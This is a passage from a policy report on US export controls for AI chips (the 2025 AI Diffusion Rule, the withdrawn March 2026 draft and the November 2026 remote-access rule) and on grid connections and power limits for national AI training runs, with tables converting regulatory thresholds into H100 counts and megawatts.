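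The exception covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. A Chinese company's request for H200s at its data centre in Shanghai is considered on its merits, but a request for the same chips at a data centre it owns in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial.

BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year as a result. The Chinese government may have limited sales. Covington reported in January that the government had told several companies it would not approve H200 imports except for purposes such as academic research. On the day BIS posted the rule, Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had said China was "rejecting" the chip.

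### Whether the controls work

In 2022 BIS justified the controls on military grounds, arguing that China was mobilising vast resources to modernise its armed forces, that civilian technology was feeding into military programmes, and that advanced computing would help that modernisation. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November 2026 rule, adds that models trained on advanced chips could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Chips are convenient to control because training takes thousands of them and the best ones all depend on American technology.

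Some evidence suggests that the controls have limited AI training in China. China has received about a seventh as much new AI computing power as the United States since 2022, and the Huawei chips at the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia use far more electricity for the same computing capacity than the newer hardware at Colossus 2. But American companies have spent far more on data centres, and nobody can observe what China would have bought without the controls. Horinger could still complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks at 40% utilisation. On that evidence, the controls make large runs in China more expensive and less frequent but do not prevent them.

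Until November 2026 the controls also left a large gap, because a Chinese company that could not import an H100 could often rent one abroad. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule that restricts this remote access and acknowledged that China had exploited such loopholes "for years".

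Critics mainly object that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected home market. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei, which uses the revenue to improve its chips, and the United States loses sales and the influence that comes from supplying the standard product. The US government has partly accepted this. In a Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) statement defending the January 2026 rule, the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

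Supporters of tight controls can reply that when H200s were offered, Beijing discouraged its companies from buying them. If the Chinese government wants domestic chips regardless, then selling H200s gives China computing power without slowing Huawei much. A critic could answer that Beijing learned from three years of restrictions not to rely on American suppliers. Both accounts fit the refusal, so it is weak evidence for either. The supporters' argument does seem the better guide to policy now, because relaxing the rules would not undo that lesson.

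The controls also burden countries that are not their target. BIS says it requires licences for shipments to some third countries because chips sold there may be diverted to buyers whom the United States would have refused. That concern is reasonable when a company with no history orders tens of thousands of accelerators, but much weaker when a public laboratory orders 66 servers. Both orders exceed the same threshold because TPP measures the speed of a single chip.

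## Limits on how many chips a country may receive

By limiting quantity, a government can treat a public laboratory that orders 66 servers differently from an unknown company that orders tens of thousands of accelerators. Since January 2025 the US government has written three sets of rules that include such limits. It abandoned the first, the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before exporters had to comply, and withdrew the second while it was still a draft. The third, in force since 19 November 2026, abolishes national quotas, but local buyers in five countries now seem to need a licence for even a single advanced chip.

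### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

The Biden administration issued this rule in its last days in office. The text, from the Bureau of Industry and Security, divides the world into three tiers:

- The top tier was the United States and 18 allies. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Norway and ten EU members (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden). The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Companies based in the top tier could buy advanced chips without a licence if they certified that they would not pass them on or rent them out for certain purposes. For buyers receiving 253,000,000 TPP or more (about 16,000 H100s), BIS also wanted a copy of the certificate.
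- The bottom tier was Country Group D:5 and Macau, where the presumption of denial stayed in place.
- The middle tier was everyone else. It included Brazil, Mexico, India, Indonesia, Singapore, Saudi Arabia, Israel and Switzerland, as well as EU members such as Poland and Portugal.

In the middle tier, each buyer could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence. The buyer had to certify that it was within the limit, and the exporter had to notify BIS of any shipment above 3,200,000 TPP (about 200 H100s). This exception did not cover sales through distributors, so a university that normally bought from a local reseller would have had to order directly from abroad.

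This allowance would have covered the 527 H100s for the hypothetical 30-billion-parameter run three times over. It renewed every calendar year, so a buyer who used all of it in 2025, 2026 and 2027 would have acquired about 5,100 H100s without applying for a licence. That many chips could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 60 days.

Larger orders needed a licence and counted against a national quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 combined. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* converts this to roughly 50,000 high-end chips. BIS would presume approval until a country reached its quota and presume denial after that. If a country's government assured the United States that it would protect the chips, BIS could as much as double the quota, to about 100,000 H100s. The quota limited the number of chips installed at any one time, so a chip that failed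 or left the country no longer counted.

A country could receive more chips than its quota allowed, because data centre operators could apply for separate allocations. An approved national operator could have 633,000,000 TPP (40,000 H100s) in each country at the start of 2025, rising in steps to 5,064,000,000 TPP (320,000 H100s) in 2027. Several such operators could work in the same country, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that their chips did not count against the national quota. A large cloud company could therefore have used up a country's quota only if it lacked this approval.

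Companies from the top tier could get approval to build almost anywhere. They could place up to 25% of their computing power outside the top tier, with no more than 7% in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American company with two million H100s could have put 140,000 of them in Brazil, nearly three times Brazil's own quota.

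Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) lists the demanding conditions that came with approval. Operators had to meet a strict US government standard for cloud security, vet their staff and account for their chips twice a year. They also could not train advanced AI models outside the top tier, so an approved operator in Brazil might have owned enough chips for a frontier-scale run without being allowed to carry one out. The rule separately controlled exports of the weights (the trained parameters) of closed models that had taken 10^26 FLOP or more to train.

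BIS argued that limits on large clusters would slow the spread of the most advanced models and leave time to understand their risks. It was also concerned about theft of model weights, which can be copied instantly to anywhere in the world. It set the operators' allocations about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

By the end of 2026, the gap between a country's allocation and the number of chips needed for the largest training run would probably have been smaller than BIS intended. The allocation for the last quarter was about 270,000 H100s, and training GPT-6 Astra in an assumed 100 days would have required about 275,000. The 275,000 figure could be off by a factor of three, but it suggests that BIS expected the largest runs to grow faster than they did.

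*The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes that every middle-tier country had the same basic quota. India, with 1.4 billion people, would have had the same 50,000-chip limit as Uruguay. A uniform quota is simple to administer, but it would have constrained large economies far more than small ones.

Chip companies and US allies protested. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports. More than a year later, the rule was still in the regulations, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). A decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, further confused the rule's status,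 according to Holland & Knight, although the office could not make BIS enforce it.

### The draft of March 2026

In early March 2026 the Commerce Department had a draft replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that companies would need US permission for virtually all exports of AI accelerators, including those to France and Japan, which the earlier rule had largely exempted.

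Larger orders would have faced more scrutiny. Press reports described a light review for orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which use the same accelerator as the B300. For orders above 200,000 chips, the buyer's government would have had to take part, and the buyer's side would have had to match the purchase with investment in the United States.

At equal utilisation, the hypothetical run would need about 230 of these chips, well within the range for light review. For very large orders, the draft replaced a fixed quota with negotiation. A rich country could have bought enough chips for a frontier-scale run if it was willing to invest in the United States, but a poorer one might have been unable to afford the investment.

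The draft was withdrawn about a week after it became public. The website of the Office of Management and Budget, which coordinates the review of new regulations, listed the withdrawal on 13 March. An official told reporters that the discussions had been preliminary, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

### The November 2026 rule and the five countries

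The November 2026 rule repeals the quotas and most of the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies while BIS collects comments and considers changes.

The US now sets no limit on how many chips most countries outside the restricted groups may import. A Mexican, Indian or Polish company can import any number of advanced chips without a licence, provided that it has no Chinese parent and neither the chips' use nor the data centre's customers trigger another control. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a Mexican company without special approval would have faced a presumption of denial once Mexico had reached its quota.

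Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand are exceptions. Advanced chips sent there need a licence because the Bureau of Industry and Security considers the risk of diversion unacceptable. The requirement also applies to transfers within a country, so a Brazilian university that buys used H100 servers from a Brazilian company needs a licence. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

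Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided the exporter reports the shipments. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre near São Paulo without a licence, while a Brazilian, French or Japanese company would need one. The rule gives public institutions in these countries a reason to rent from American companies instead of buying their own machines, which is awkward for a government that wants a national model partly to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers. The rule is also relevant to Brazil's plan to buy a supercomputer.

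The AI Diffusion Rule's allowance of 1,700 H100s a year has almost certainly ended. Morrison Foerster reports that the new rule removes a number of the earlier rule's licence exceptions. The firm names one that remains, for companies that develop, manufacture or store chips and servers. BIS gives no minimum quantity for the five countries, so a local buyer there very likely needs a licence for even one chip.

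The surviving exception should let a private server factory in Malaysia keep receiving chips for customers elsewhere, except in D:5 countries or Macau. It excludes AI training, so a laboratory cannot use it.

A national training run in the five countries now depends on how quickly and how strictly BIS reviews licence applications, and the rule is too new for BIS to have a record of decisions under it. Small buyers in Vietnam are also worse off than they would have been under the rule that BIS never enforced. That rule put Vietnam in the middle tier, so a laboratory there could have imported the 527 H100s without the licence it now needs.

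A country could not easily avoid the requirement by designing its own chips. Few companies can manufacture advanced chips, and US regulations require them to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre accelerator unless the designer is approved or there is evidence to the contrary. The November rule gives designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

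### Data centres that serve Chinese companies

The rule's other limit applies to data centres anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the site will give companies from D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12,000,000 TPP, or about 758 H100s or 333 B300s. A company counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. BIS reviews these licence applications case by case.

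*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that the new control applies to the chips rather than to the rental of computing power. BIS has not fully reversed its 2009 view that such rental is not an export. The control also covers later changes of use, so if a data centre in Mexico imports 2,000 H100s for local customers and later wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, the owner or operator must get a licence first.

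The limit covers the combined computing power of "linked data centres", which are sites networked to work as a single whole by sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data. If an operator rents 300 H100s to Chinese companies at each of three sites, each site provides about 4,750,000 TPP, well below the limit. If the sites are linked, they provide about 14,240,000 TPP together, and the operator needs a licence. Without this provision, an operator could avoid the limit by dividing a large cluster among several buildings.

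Unlinked sites can still each stay below the limit. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and use them for experiments or to serve users, but it could not combine them for one large training run using ordinary methods.

At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s running for a full year would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a hundredth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The limit therefore prevents unlicensed access to anything near the computing power of a frontier-scale run, but it allows enough chips to complete a run slightly larger than the hypothetical one in 60 days.

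BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that users see in online shops and on social media, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security. An operator with such customers will need to know what they run on its chips, since the same chips can be used to train a language model.

Data centres that gave Chinese companies this much computing power before the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Chips already on their way when the rule took effect have a separate 30-day grace period under certain conditions.

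This control can also affect a national project with no Chinese involvement. A Mexican laboratory might place its servers in a commercial data centre whose other customers include large Chinese companies. The exporter might then need a licence for the laboratory's chips, because the site exceeds the limit. Before signing a contract, the laboratory would need to ask who else uses the building and any sites linked to it.

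### The limits in chips and megawatts

The table converts the limits using 15,824 TPP and 1.4 kW per H100. For the GB300, it uses the B300's 16-bit score of 36,000 TPP and about 1.2 kW per H100-equivalent, based on the more efficient hardware at Colossus 2.

| Limit | TPP | H100-equivalents | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced)** | | | |
| Shipment that exporter must report | 3,200,000 | 202 | 0.3 MW |
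| Middle-tier buyer, per year without a licence | 26,900,000 | 1,700 | 2.4 MW |
| Top-tier buyer whose certificate goes to BIS | 253,000,000 | 16,000 | 22 MW |
| Middle-tier country, 2025–27 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 | 70 MW |
| The same, with government assurances | 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 | 140 MW |
| Approved national operator, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 | 56 MW |
| Approved national operator, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 | 448 MW |
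| **March 2026 draft (withdrawn)** | | | |
| Light review, up to 1,000 GB300s | 36,000,000 | 2,300 | 2.7 MW |
| Government involvement, above 200,000 GB300s | 7,200,000,000 | 455,000 | 540 MW |
| **November 2026 rule (in force)** | | | |
| Local buyer in the five countries | 15,824 (one H100) | 1 | 0.0014 MW |
| Data centre serving D:5 or Macau companies | 12,000,000 | 758 | 1.1 MW |

A buyer that ran the old licence-free allowance of 1,700 H100s at one urban site in Brazil or Mexico would have drawn 2.4 MW, well above the 1 MW grid threshold. For an ordinary national training run, the capacity of the local electrical transformer would have been a more likely obstacle than BIS export limits.

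A country that put its full national quota of 50,000 H100s into one project could have completed about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, which is within the range of frontier-scale runs at the end of 2026. A run the size of GPT-6 Astra would have taken about eighteen months with the same chips. In practice, several companies and public bodies would have shared the quota, and few would have given up their chips for a single training run.

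These limits are measured in computing power, so a country reaches them with fewer chips if the chips are newer. About 22,000 B300s would have filled the same national quota as 50,000 H100s and drawn roughly 59 MW instead of 70 MW. More efficient chips therefore help a country with a weak grid, but they would not have given it more computing power under the quota.

### Reasons, objections and responses

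The November rule is meant to make it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips they are not allowed to buy, or to obtain them through diversion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as bringing controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

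Politics may have affected the rule's timing. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, who was then out of office as Nvidia's chief executive. But companies had expected a rule on remote access for some time, so the scandal is unlikely to explain that part of the rule.

BIS also wants other governments to help with enforcement. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a move to a more restrictive US country group. Mexico and India currently face no destination-based licence requirement for advanced chips, but the US could impose one if their companies became a route to China.

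One of the main legal disputes for companies is over data centres that rented chips to Chinese companies before November. These data centres could cite BIS's 2009 opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legal status of those earlier projects significant but contestable. The firm also lists the 12,000,000 TPP threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as key issues for comment. Exporters, factories and data centres must now investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners, which is much easier for a global cloud company than for a small local operator.

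The lack of a minimum quantity is harder to justify for public laboratories than for unknown trading companies. BIS could argue that smugglers would exploit any allowance by splitting a large order among shell companies. That was a real danger under the old exception, which relied partly on the buyer's own certificate, but it does not justify requiring a well-known university to get a licence for one server. An allowance for named public institutions would be hard for smugglers to use and would cover most national training runs.

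Singapore's government is reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Governments and companies can send BIS comments until 19 January 2027. Existing data centres with large Chinese customers must have their licences four weeks later, so they will probably have to apply before they know whether BIS will change the threshold.

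## Connecting a training site to the grid

A laboratory with chips and an export licence still needs a grid connection, meaning the physical link to the network and the agreement that lets it draw a stated amount of power. Even a company as large as Microsoft has AI chips in inventory because it lacks the power to run them, according to *The battle for megawatts* (Tokarev, 2026), an opinion piece by an investor in AI infrastructure.

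### What changes between 1 MW and 1,000 MW

The power that a line delivers depends on its voltage and current:

Power ≈ 1.73 × voltage × current

Doubling the current in a line quadruples the heat it produces, so engineers supply bigger loads at higher voltages, which deliver the same power with less current. A feeder, the line that carries power from a substation to the customers in a district, often runs at about 11,000 volts (11 kV). At that voltage, a 1 MW load draws about 52 amperes, and many feeders have that much spare capacity. A 10 MW load draws 525 amperes, roughly all that one feeder can carry. A 100 MW load would draw 5,250 amperes, so the site connects at a higher voltage, such as 132 kV, where it draws about 440 amperes. It then needs its own substation, with transformers to lower the voltage and switchgear (breakers and switches) to isolate faulty equipment.

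The wait for a grid connection depends on the local network and the size of the request. MEED's *AI is creating a grid capacity problem* (2026) reports that developers in Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin can wait seven to ten years. In the United States, large transformers now take more than two years to arrive, compared with about 50 weeks before the pandemic, according to Tokarev.

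The figures in the table are based on 2 kW of connection capacity per H100 and 40% utilisation. The voltages and equipment listed are typical but vary between countries.

| Connection | H100s | Run completed in 60 days | Typical voltage | Equipment | Who decides | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 500 | 10^24 FLOP | 10–35 kV | Existing feeder, transformer on site | Local network company | Often months, if the feeder has room |
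| 10 MW | 5,000 | 10^25 FLOP | 10–35 kV, or 66–132 kV | Dedicated feeders or a small substation | Local network company | Often a year or more, if the site needs a substation |
| 100 MW | 50,000 | 10^26 FLOP | 110–230 kV | Own substation with several large transformers | Transmission operator | Over two years for a new US transformer (Tokarev); 7–10 years in crowded European hubs (MEED) |
| 1,000 MW | 500,000 | 10^27 FLOP | 220–500 kV | Several substations, usually new transmission lines | Transmission operator, plus the authorities that approve line routes | As for 100 MW, plus time to approve and build lines |

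An ordinary national training run therefore falls in the top two rows, so a local network company can often supply it with existing equipment, but a frontier-scale run needs a connection to the transmission network.

### From application to energisation

The developer first sends the network company an application stating the site, the maximum power it needs and the date it needs it. Many network companies now also require evidence that the project is real. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), which compares connection policies in 17 markets, finds that such requirements are simple to introduce and easy for credible developers to meet. But it finds minimal evidence that they speed up connections.

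Engineers then model the network with the new load added. They check whether any line or transformer would overload, including when other equipment fails, and work out what the company must reinforce. These studies are badly backlogged in the United States. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) reports that the median power plant waited less than 20 months for its connection in 2005 and 55 months by 2023. Those figures are for power plants, so they are only a rough guide to data centre waits.

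Applications wait in a queue, often on a first-come, first-served basis. Each study depends on assumptions about the projects ahead, so if one of them withdraws, engineers may need to redo the studies for those behind it. Many of the projects ahead may never have been serious. Developers in South Korea have applied to connect 732 new data centres by 2029, totalling 49.4 GW of load, according to 김 (2026), in *AIDC·반도체 산단에 ‘전력 허수 경보’…정밀 수요예측 체계 시급[대한민국 전기국가 2035⑤]*. An audit of the national utility, KEPCO, found that 67.7% of the notices it received about future electricity use were phantom demand. If the same share of the 49.4 GW were phantom, about 16 GW would be real.

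Governments have tried several ways to clear these queues. Great Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem (2025), plans to review who may join the queue and stay in it. India went further with suppliers, revoking grid access in September 2025 for about 17 GW of delayed clean-energy projects to make room for finished ones, as TechNode Global reports. Other operators rank applicants. In Singapore a data centre must serve national strategic objectives, Spain ranks applications by sustainability, and German operators give more weight to technical readiness. A public laboratory training a national model could do well under Singapore's test, but its purpose would not help it in a first-come, first-served queue.

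The developer then pays for grid reinforcement, usually with a deposit. BloombergNEF finds stronger evidence for financial commitments than for paperwork requirements. When Ohio Power introduced a tariff for large loads, the demand waiting to connect to its network fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW. Under a draft Texas rule described in Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*, a developer that withdraws or misses its milestones would lose much of its deposit. The utility would first cover its costs from the deposit and then keep 80% of what remained. To get a full refund, the developer would have to operate at the contracted peak for five years, so a site built for a single training run would need other work for its chips.

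Equipment delays can stall construction even after the developer has paid. A site that needs a large transformer can't be finished until it arrives, so the order date matters more than the building schedule. Finally, the network company tests the protection equipment and energises the site, and the operator raises the load in stages.

### National lines for large loads

Ireland has some of the lowest lines. Data centres use nearly a quarter of its electricity, and network operators effectively stopped connecting new ones around Dublin for three years, according to Tokarev. In December 2025 the Irish regulator opened a way back, with conditions. They depend on a site's maximum import capacity, the most power it may draw, measured in megavolt-amperes (MVA). For a modern data centre, 1 MVA is close to 1 MW. Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025) gives three bands:

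- Below 1 MVA, a data centre has no duty to generate power, though the network operator should still consider its location.
- From 1 MVA to just under 10 MVA, it must have its own generating unit that can cover its entire maximum import.
- From 10 MVA, it must provide generation or storage on site or electrically close by, with a separate grid connection, and this capacity must take part in the electricity market.

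Every site of 1 MVA or more must also match at least 80% of its annual demand with additional renewable electricity generated in the Republic, and has six years from energisation to do so.

The hypothetical 30-billion-parameter run, with 1.07 MW of planned capacity, would slightly exceed the lowest threshold of 1 MVA. Using 480 H100s instead of 527 would bring it under the threshold and lengthen the run by about six days. Renting space in an existing data centre should also avoid the policy, because it applies to new connection applications.

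South Korea's main threshold is 10 MW: in designated regions, projects of that size or larger must complete a grid-impact assessment (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026*). Since 16 November 2026 the pass mark has been 70 points out of 100, or 75 for data centres in the Seoul region that use large amounts of power around the clock (이, 2026, *데이터센터 수도권 진입장벽 더 높인다*). Technical criteria carry 55 points, and the other 45 cover matters such as the local economy and national policy. Spare supply in the area is worth 25 points, so a data centre that needs 75 and scored nothing for spare supply would need full marks on everything else, before bonuses and deductions. The industry objects that the higher mark discriminates against one type of business.

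Outside the Seoul region, however, a draft decree would exempt AI data centres of up to 50 MW from the assessment, starting on 10 March 2027 (박, 2026, *비수도권 50MW 이하 AIDC 전력평가 면제...지원 기준 구체화*). A 50 MW connection could supply 25,000 H100s, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about four months. A Korean developer could therefore carry out a run at the bottom of the current frontier range without an assessment. Many applicants' projects would still be too large to qualify. The 64 projects that officials assessed outside the Seoul region during the pilot scheme averaged about 109 MW.

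The exemption could also attract speculators. In September, *AIDC '알박기' 막아야”…전력계통평가 신청 물량 93%가 데이터센터* (최, 2026) found no provision to stop developers from holding good sites without building on them. To address this, the November draft requires a declared construction date within a year of notification. The exemption would not guarantee electricity either. Under a separate law, KEPCO can refuse to supply 5 MW or more if the grid would be overloaded, according to Asia Business Daily.

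Texas Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law on large electricity users, sets its threshold at 75 MW. The draft rule of March 2026 would impose substantial financial and disclosure requirements on new loads of that size, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*. A committee version of the bill, the Texas Legislature's *C.S.S.B. No. 6*, requires these customers to contribute to the utility's cost of connecting them. A 10^25 FLOP training run that took 60 days would draw less than 75 MW, so these requirements would not apply to it.

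| Place | Line | Consequence | H100s at the line | 60-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 1 MVA | Own generation, 80% renewable matching | 500 | 10^24 FLOP |
| South Korea | 5 MW | KEPCO may refuse if the grid would be overloaded | 2,500 | 5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Ireland | 10 MVA | Separately connected generation or storage | 5,000 | 10^25 FLOP |
| South Korea | 10 MW | Grid-impact assessment | 5,000 | 10^25 FLOP |
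| South Korea outside the Seoul region (draft) | 50 MW | Upper limit of the exemption | 25,000 | 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Texas | 75 MW | Connection standards for large loads | 37,500 | 8 × 10^25 FLOP |

In the most congested places, a developer may not be able to get a grid connection at all. MEED reports that the Netherlands and Frankfurt have "effectively banned" new connections until at least 2030 because of grid congestion. Tokarev describes the Frankfurt policy more mildly, as zoning that controls where data centres may go. Both accounts could be right, since a city can zone land for data centres that its network has no capacity to supply. New York State instead paused certain environmental permits for new large data centres in July 2026, for up to a year.

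BloombergNEF also considers how these policies might work in Brazil, India, Indonesia and Malaysia, which it describes as very different markets. In some emerging markets, grid access is relatively fast but the power comes largely from coal, so connecting data centres faster would mean burning more coal unless cleaner capacity grows as well. A national training run there might get its connection without much trouble, but in Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia a local buyer would still need a US licence for the chips.

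### Generating power on site

A developer that can't wait for a grid connection can build its own power plant, usually gas-fired. BloombergNEF has counted 181 GW of gas plants announced alongside data centres worldwide, including 165 GW in the United States (EconoTimes, *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers*, 2026). Developers may not build all of them.

The extra cost of on-site power is rarely a reason to wait for a grid connection. At the Mexican tariff and the $2 rental price in section 1, on-site power that cost twice as much as grid power would add only about 6% to the cost of computing. Leaving the 50,000 H100s at a 100 MW site idle for a year would cost the owner far more, about $880 million in lost revenue at that rental price.

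A small public project gains less from its own power plant. The generator will last for decades but the training run only two months, so the laboratory needs another use for the power afterwards or a supplier willing to rent it the equipment. A site with no grid connection also needs spare generators to cover repairs and breakdowns, and its plant must adjust its output to match the swings in load that Newkirk and colleagues recorded during training. A national grid absorbs the swings from a project this small much more easily.

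On-site power doesn't always let a developer avoid the grid connection queue. In Ireland, a data centre of 10 MVA or more must apply for a separate grid connection for the generation it provides. Government policy also opposes "islanded" data centres, which have no grid connection and run mainly on their own fossil fuels. Texas lets a large load share a site with an existing power plant, subject to approval. Under a rule published by the Texas Secretary of State, the grid operator, ERCOT, has 120 days to study the proposal, and the state's utility commission then has 60 days to decide.

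BloombergNEF estimates that the announced US plants, if developers built and ran all of them, would add emissions equal to 10% of the US power sector's 2025 total. Many developers intend their plants as a stopgap until they get a grid connection, but a plant that is already paid for may be cheap enough to keep running. Developers have used little solar and wind power so far because both sources need more land and can't produce power on demand.

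### Accepting cuts at peak times

Networks need enough capacity for the few hours a year when demand is highest, and most have spare capacity the rest of the time. Under a flexible, or "non-firm", connection, a site agrees to reduce its load in those hours. The network company may then be able to connect the site before it finishes reinforcing the grid, or without reinforcing it at all. Ember's *Data centres for grids* finds that this flexibility could reduce stress on the grid and the need for new investment. Gillett complains that applicants get too little credit for offering it in US connection studies.

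Some cuts in power use are compulsory. Senate Bill 6 requires Texas to develop both mandatory and voluntary programmes for reducing large loads, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill 6 reforms interconnection and co-location rules for data centers*. In Ireland, data centres that meet the generation requirements are exempt from mandatory cuts, but the grid operator will reduce the power they may draw if their generating units prove unreliable.

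Training suits these arrangements better than serving users does, because nobody is waiting for an answer. The software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and the other values needed to resume. The hypothetical model's checkpoint is a few hundred gigabytes, which a storage system writing 5 gigabytes a second can save in a minute or two. With a few minutes' warning, the operator can save, stop and later continue from the same point. If the power fails without warning, the run loses the work done since the last checkpoint, which is up to an hour's worth if the software saves hourly.

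The Beam run in section 1 lost about a seventh of its output to slow warm-ups after restarts, so a few long power cuts do less damage than many short ones. The operator can also slow the chips down instead of stopping them, but has to slow all of them together, because in ordinary training the fast chips wait for the slowest.

Suppose the network company cuts power to the hypothetical run for four hours on each of ten evenings, and each restart takes an hour. The run loses 50 hours and finishes about two days late. The idle chips cost about $53,000, compared with $1.5 million for the whole run. For 50,000 H100s, the same cuts would cost $5 million, a small fraction of the cost of waiting a year for a firm connection.

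However, the contract needs to limit how many hours a year the network company can cut off the site. At 1,000 hours, the site could lose about 11% of its time, and those hours might come close together in a heatwave or a cold spell. Unlike a commercial data centre, a laboratory with a 60-day training run can easily reduce this risk by training in the season when electricity demand is low.

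## How much load a national grid can carry in one place

A 1 GW campus can be too large for the national grid even if it has a substation, transmission lines and a signed connection agreement. The country's power plants must be able to supply the campus during the hour of highest demand each year, and the grid must stay stable if the whole campus suddenly stops drawing power, both of which are much harder on a small grid.

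### A campus as a share of peak demand

The table compares three loads with the peak demand of six grids. The first two figures are weekday peaks for Ireland and Northern Ireland in one week of early September 2026, from the *Weekly Operational Constraints Update* (2026) by their transmission grid operators, EirGrid and SONI. Annual peaks there are higher. The figures for the whole island, Great Britain and Texas come from EirGrid's *Fault Ride Through Issue Update and Assessment of Alternative Solutions* (2026). The Dominion zone, which includes the data centres of northern Virginia, set its record in July 2026, according to Wharton's *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026).

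| Grid | Peak demand | 5 MW | 100 MW | 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland (September week) | 1.05 GW | 0.5% | 10% | 95% |
| Ireland (September week) | 4.65 GW | 0.1% | 2% | 22% |
| Island of Ireland (annual) | 7.5 GW | 0.07% | 1.3% | 13% |
| Dominion zone, United States | 25.2 GW | 0.02% | 0.4% | 4% |
| Great Britain | 45 GW | 0.01% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Texas | 86 GW | 0.006% | 0.1% | 1.2% |

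A 5 MW site, enough for a training run of about 5 × 10^24 FLOP in 60 days, is a negligible load on all of these grids. A 1 GW campus would take about 2% of Mexico's peak demand of roughly 50 GW, and about 1% of Brazil's peak of roughly 100 GW.

A country can have plenty of spare energy over a year and still lack capacity at the peak hour. Suppose its reliable power plants can produce 11 GW, and demand averages 6.5 GW but peaks at 10 GW. On average, 4.5 GW of capacity is idle, enough to supply four 1 GW campuses. At the peak hour only 1 GW is idle, and the operator needs much of that in reserve in case a plant fails. The country could run one campus for most of the year if the campus shut down during the hours with the least spare capacity. Countries that depend on hydropower can have the opposite problem, with enough turbines for the peak hour but too little water in a dry year.

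The grid must also be able to deliver spare capacity to the campus. In that September week, the lines between Ireland and Northern Ireland could carry only about 390 MW in either direction. Even with all of that and the full 441 MW from the undersea cable to Scotland, a 1 GW campus near Belfast would have needed about 170 MW from local plants, and those plants and links already serve other customers.

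### What happens when a large load disappears

Most generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step, at a speed that corresponds to 50 cycles per second (50 Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in the United States, Brazil and Mexico. If a large load disappears, the power plants briefly produce more than customers use. The surplus speeds up the generators, and the frequency rises. Heavy spinning machines resist the change because they store kinetic energy, which engineers call the system's inertia:

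Initial rise in frequency (Hz per second) = lost load × normal frequency ÷ (2 × stored kinetic energy)

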